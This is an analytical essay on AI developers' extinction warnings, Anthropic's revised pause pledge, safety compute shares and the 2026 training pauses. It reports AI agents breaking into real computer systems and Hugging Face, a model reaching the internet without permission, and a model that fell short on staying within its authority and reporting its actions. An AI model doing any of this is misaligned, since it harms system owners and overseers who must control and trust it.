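Some critics worry more about whether people think they can do anything about AI than about where their attention goes. Prospect's article blames the industry for the myth that brilliant men invent things most people can't understand, and for the belief that technical progress is as inevitable as a law of nature. Someone who accepts both will leave the decisions to the engineers. Goudarzi objected that AI is not a tsunami, and that people who find it so frightening could slow it down. Gebru told CNN in late 2026 that "we all have the ability to act", according to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. She also warned that treating AI purely as a security issue takes decisions about it out of public debate.

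There is some evidence that talk of extinction doesn't move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI, argue that such talk has not produced sustained mobilisation, and that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see themselves in the story, but they don't include a feeling of powerlessness among their explanations. The paper predates the alarm of September 2026, which may have changed how people respond.

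This finding is in tension with the claim that the warnings distract people, because a message that people dismiss can't take up much of their attention. Both could be true if the warnings mainly hold the attention of legislators and editors rather than most voters. An experiment could test the claim about powerlessness directly by asking people, after they read such warnings, whether they think citizens can influence how companies build AI. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants how powerful AI seemed and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI, but the main text of their article gives no results for those questions.

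If the warnings do make people give up, the likely cause is the claim that nobody can stop AI. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes a passage from Bender and Hanna's book that attributes this belief to both enthusiasts and doomsayers. Altman expressed it in his 2015 email to Musk, but Yudkowsky, Soares and Sanders, who want a ban, don't share it.

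### Rules that serve both concerns

People who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction already want some of the same laws. In their 2023 reply to the call for a pause, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media. They also wanted developers to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products do. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, written after the attack on Hugging Face, similarly calls for aggressive government regulation, but out of fear of the technology itself.

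A law could give independent auditors access to a company's models and records, require the company to report serious failures, and make it pay for the harm it causes. An auditor could use those powers to check whether hiring software rejects qualified women, or whether a frontier model will break into computers without permission. The tests would differ, but legislators would have to create the powers only once. Building data centres more slowly could also help with both present harms and extinction risk, because it would save energy and limit the computing power available for training. A reader of Calo's article argued more broadly that not developing AI would also avoid the other harms Calo listed.

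Policies against extinction and policies against present harms overlap only in part. A law that exempts smaller developers, as California's SB 53 mostly does, would not cover a small company that sells face recognition to the police. Liability works better against false arrests and cyberattacks than against extinction. Enforcing a worldwide ban on superintelligence could add to the surveillance that Bender and Hanna want to reduce.

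## Whether developers believe their own warnings

A dentist tells a patient that she needs a root canal, for which he will charge $1,500. Whether the tooth is infected, whether he thinks it is, and whether he profits from saying so are separate questions. He may earn the fee after sincerely misreading the X-ray of a healthy tooth. He may also earn it after barely looking at the X-ray because he wanted the money so much, and the tooth may be infected anyway.

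Concluding that a developer's warning about superintelligence is false because the developer sells AI is an example of the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim true or false by its origin. A patient would make the same mistake if she decided that her tooth must be healthy because the dentist would profit from treating it. The dentist's fee is still a good reason to ask someone who won't do the work, and people can get such second opinions on superintelligence. Bengio is an academic, Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey were academics too. Optimists can also have financial interests. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried, but he runs an AI company, so any reason to dismiss Amodei's fears because he sells AI would apply to LeCun's confidence as well.

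Sincerity matters for other reasons. It helps to know whether developers mean what they say when they make claims about unreleased models that outsiders can't check, or promises that may one day cost them billions of dollars.

### What they said before they had companies

In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace recalls about twenty people near San Francisco who worried about AI in 2009. In October 2013, before he worked in the technology industry, Amodei debated strategy on AI risk with Yudkowsky and others in a conversation recorded in 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. He asked for much the same cooperation in September 2026.

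Musk's public warnings of 2014 came more than a year before he co-founded OpenAI. Altman's blog post of February 2015 is weaker evidence of sincere belief. By that May he was proposing a new AI laboratory to Musk, so he may already have had one in mind when he wrote the post.

These statements rule out the idea that the three men invented the danger to sell products they already had. But someone who believed a warning in 2013 could still exaggerate it in 2026. One of Grace's readers pointed out that people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to start AI companies. We should therefore expect the heads of these companies to be unusually worried, even without a plot. The same reader added that people rarely hold beliefs that seriously threaten their income, so this belief may be less inconvenient for the companies than it looks.

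People in the same company can also differ. In 2017 Amodei hired the lawyer Page Hedley to advise OpenAI on policy, and Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would avoid a race. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

### People who left

Giving up money is better evidence of belief than making a speech. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he stood to lose about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it wouldn't cancel anyone's vested shares, but he made his decision before he knew that.

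Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could gain if talk of danger makes AI companies more valuable, but that gain is speculative, unlike the loss of his Anthropic shares.

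A resignation shows only what the person resigning believes, not what the chief executive does. However, in a post quoted in Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon wrote that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, they understate their fears in public rather than exaggerate them, though this is one man's account of private conversations.

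Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic as its head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic advertises itself as the careful choice, so it would be unlikely to want him to say that.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out which safeguards the company needed before it trained more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a sentence saying that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes this as a commitment to pause.

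Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to delay a highly capable model in only two cases. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise holds for as long as the company thinks its lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has the danger under control and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic's leaders say they fear.

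Anthropic's main argument is that if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that no company could provide some of the later safeguards alone. The company also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

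The argument about careless rivals is coherent, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals. By 2026 the promise was much closer to constraining it. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. To its credit, it changed the policy openly instead, saying that loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. Many outsiders still regard the change as a broken commitment, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy is voluntary, so Anthropic can rewrite it, and it issued three more versions by the end of May.

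### Computing power for safety

Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it classified research as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* includes Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on computing.

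Developers often say that competition prevents them from doing more about safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers a way to test that claim. In this economic model, a developer can take computing power for safety either from its work on better AI models or from its customers. Taking it from customers doesn't delay the next AI model. In one case, doing this early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. If the catastrophe is extinction, that reduction saves 880 million of the eight billion people alive, in expectation.

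The result depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. A developer that serves fewer customers also earns less, so it may be able to buy less computing power later. But if Anthropic's leaders think the danger is around 10% or more, and that extra computing power would help, they need a better explanation for 6% than the speed of their rivals' research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says only that the company would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace.

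Anthropic at least published a number. In July 2023 OpenAI promised safety work at least 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. That amount becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total each time the company buys more chips, so the pledge is not necessarily more generous than Anthropic's 6%.

### The pauses of 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, and that tighter security had been expensive and had delayed research. New monitoring alone increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

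Anthropic also paused some AI training after its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The company stopped outside tests of this kind and suspended its riskiest reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had restarted most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safety rules.

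In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because one of them had reached the internet without permission. It restarted on 1 October, after using other agents to attack its defences and fixing the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier that year. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

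OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model fell short on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done, according to Hindustan Times.

The companies did more than talk, since these pauses cost them money while rivals were close behind. But even a company that had never thought about extinction would want to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers, because break-ins could lead to lawsuits and anger governments. Few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, either. The pauses were also short, and releases continued. Anthropic released one model ten days after Amodei's September essay and another six days after that.

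Anthropic's next delay is better evidence that it believes its warnings. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that the company put off the first stage of training for its next flagship model by six weeks, to January 2027. It also moved more than 100 specialists to safety work and barred itself from using a new model to speed up further development for 14 days after training. Amodei said the main danger was AI improving itself faster than people could supervise it. That concern is much closer to the fear of extinction than concern about a badly secured test is. Anthropic's February policy didn't require a delay in a close race, so the company did more than it had promised.

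### Amodei's promise to investors

On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and added that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reports. The promise sounds stronger than the February policy, which made delay depend on competitors, but it is also vaguer because he didn't say what evidence of safety would be enough or who would judge.

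In an interview the same day, he compared AI's help with research to a car that can go 200 miles an hour when its driver is used to 60, and said Anthropic might drive at 90. Even that slower pace is 50% faster than the old one. According to Huamani, METR had recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would be 120 miles an hour in the car comparison. The comparison is loose, and METR's finding came before the delay to January, but both suggest that "pacing" still meant accelerating.

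Amodei also had a lot to gain. His fortune rose from just over $14 billion before the sale to $22.7 billion that afternoon. He and the other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledge is not binding. If they keep it, greed becomes a weaker explanation, though they could still be motivated by the enjoyment of power or of being right.

### How Altman's message changed

Altman warned of extinction and asked for regulation in 2015, and did both again in 2023. By March 2025, the leading companies, including OpenAI, were talking mostly about growth and competition with China.

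By September 2026 Altman sounded alarmed again. He said that even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable", and that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public that year, partly for safety reasons. OpenAI also asked for mandatory national rules. But about a week later, just after Trump had rejected new rules, Altman argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia took the same view.

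Altman described the danger in similar terms in 2015 and 2026. He changed his mind more often about what to do, usually in the direction that suited whoever held power in Washington. That is a reason to doubt his commitment to any particular remedy, but it doesn't show that his fear is feigned, since a frightened person may also stop asking for a law that the president has ruled out.

### Three explanations

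The leaders may sincerely fear superintelligence but think that if they stopped alone, someone worse would build it. That would explain why Amodei has warned about it for so long and keeps building. It would also fit what Anthropic said in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports that the company would pause only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same.

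Self-interest may also distort developers' beliefs without their noticing. A chief executive could sincerely fear extinction and still believe too easily that his own company is the safest one to build the technology. Coxon described something like this at Anthropic, where what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead.

Developers may also say what is useful without believing it. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, thinks the calls for caution were meant partly to win over investors. But the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in the two trading days after Amodei's September essay, and recovered after he and Altman stressed that a slower pace wouldn't mean less investment. Amodei had also published his most optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024 while Anthropic was raising money, which would be an odd choice if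 he thought fear attracted investors.

Developers can also play danger down for strategic reasons. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, and not a sign of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which blamed poor security but also two faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

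The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin lists the letter among nine examples of Anthropic's conduct that he thinks conflict with its warnings. The list also includes the company's enormous computing deals, its heavy use of AI to speed up AI research, and a draft federal bill it shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In a reply that Mowshowitz prints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei admits that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better, and lists safety measures that lost the company money.

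Two of Amodei's examples are hard to explain as publicity. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser rules. Anthropic also had Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, which Amodei thinks used up much of its several-month lead. Olson suspected that the limited release was itself marketing, but four months without general sales is a large sacrifice for publicity. Mowshowitz agrees that such choices were expensive, though he thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons.

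The three explanations predict different conduct in some situations:

| Situation | Sincere belief under competition | Belief bent by self-interest | Strategic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals offer a slowdown that outsiders can verify | Joins, even if it loses its lead | Keeps finding the terms or the rivals untrustworthy | Praises the offer but avoids binding terms |
| The company has a clear lead | Spends the lead on safety | Decides the lead is too small to spend | Releases its model as soon as that pays |
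| A safety measure costs revenue but doesn't slow research | Adopts it before anything goes wrong | Adopts it once an accident makes the danger hard to ignore | Adopts it if customers or officials will notice |
| The company talks privately to officials | Gives the same warning as in public | Gives the same warning, with reasons to carry on | Changes the warning to suit the listener |

Anthropic's record contains some evidence for each explanation. Its decision to hold back Mythos fits sincere belief, most of the summer's pauses fit belief biased by self-interest, and the letter to Congress fits strategic speech. OpenAI's pauses also came after accidents, and its changing views on regulation fit strategic speech better than Anthropic's record does. But people within a company can differ, and Altman, Brockman and the safety staff may each need a different explanation.

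Better information about how companies use their computing power would make some of these tests possible. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing and publish audited totals. In their example, a developer going at full speed uses 66% of its computing to make models more capable, while one that has slowed down uses 20% for that and 51% to serve customers. They warn that companies could cheat a simple version of the scheme, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. A developer that says it would slow down if others did has good reason to support such audits, because without them it could not tell whether the others had slowed down.

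Anthropic may face a simpler test in January. If its safety work isn't finished by then and OpenAI has released a better model, Amodei will have to postpone training again or break the promise he made to his shareholders.
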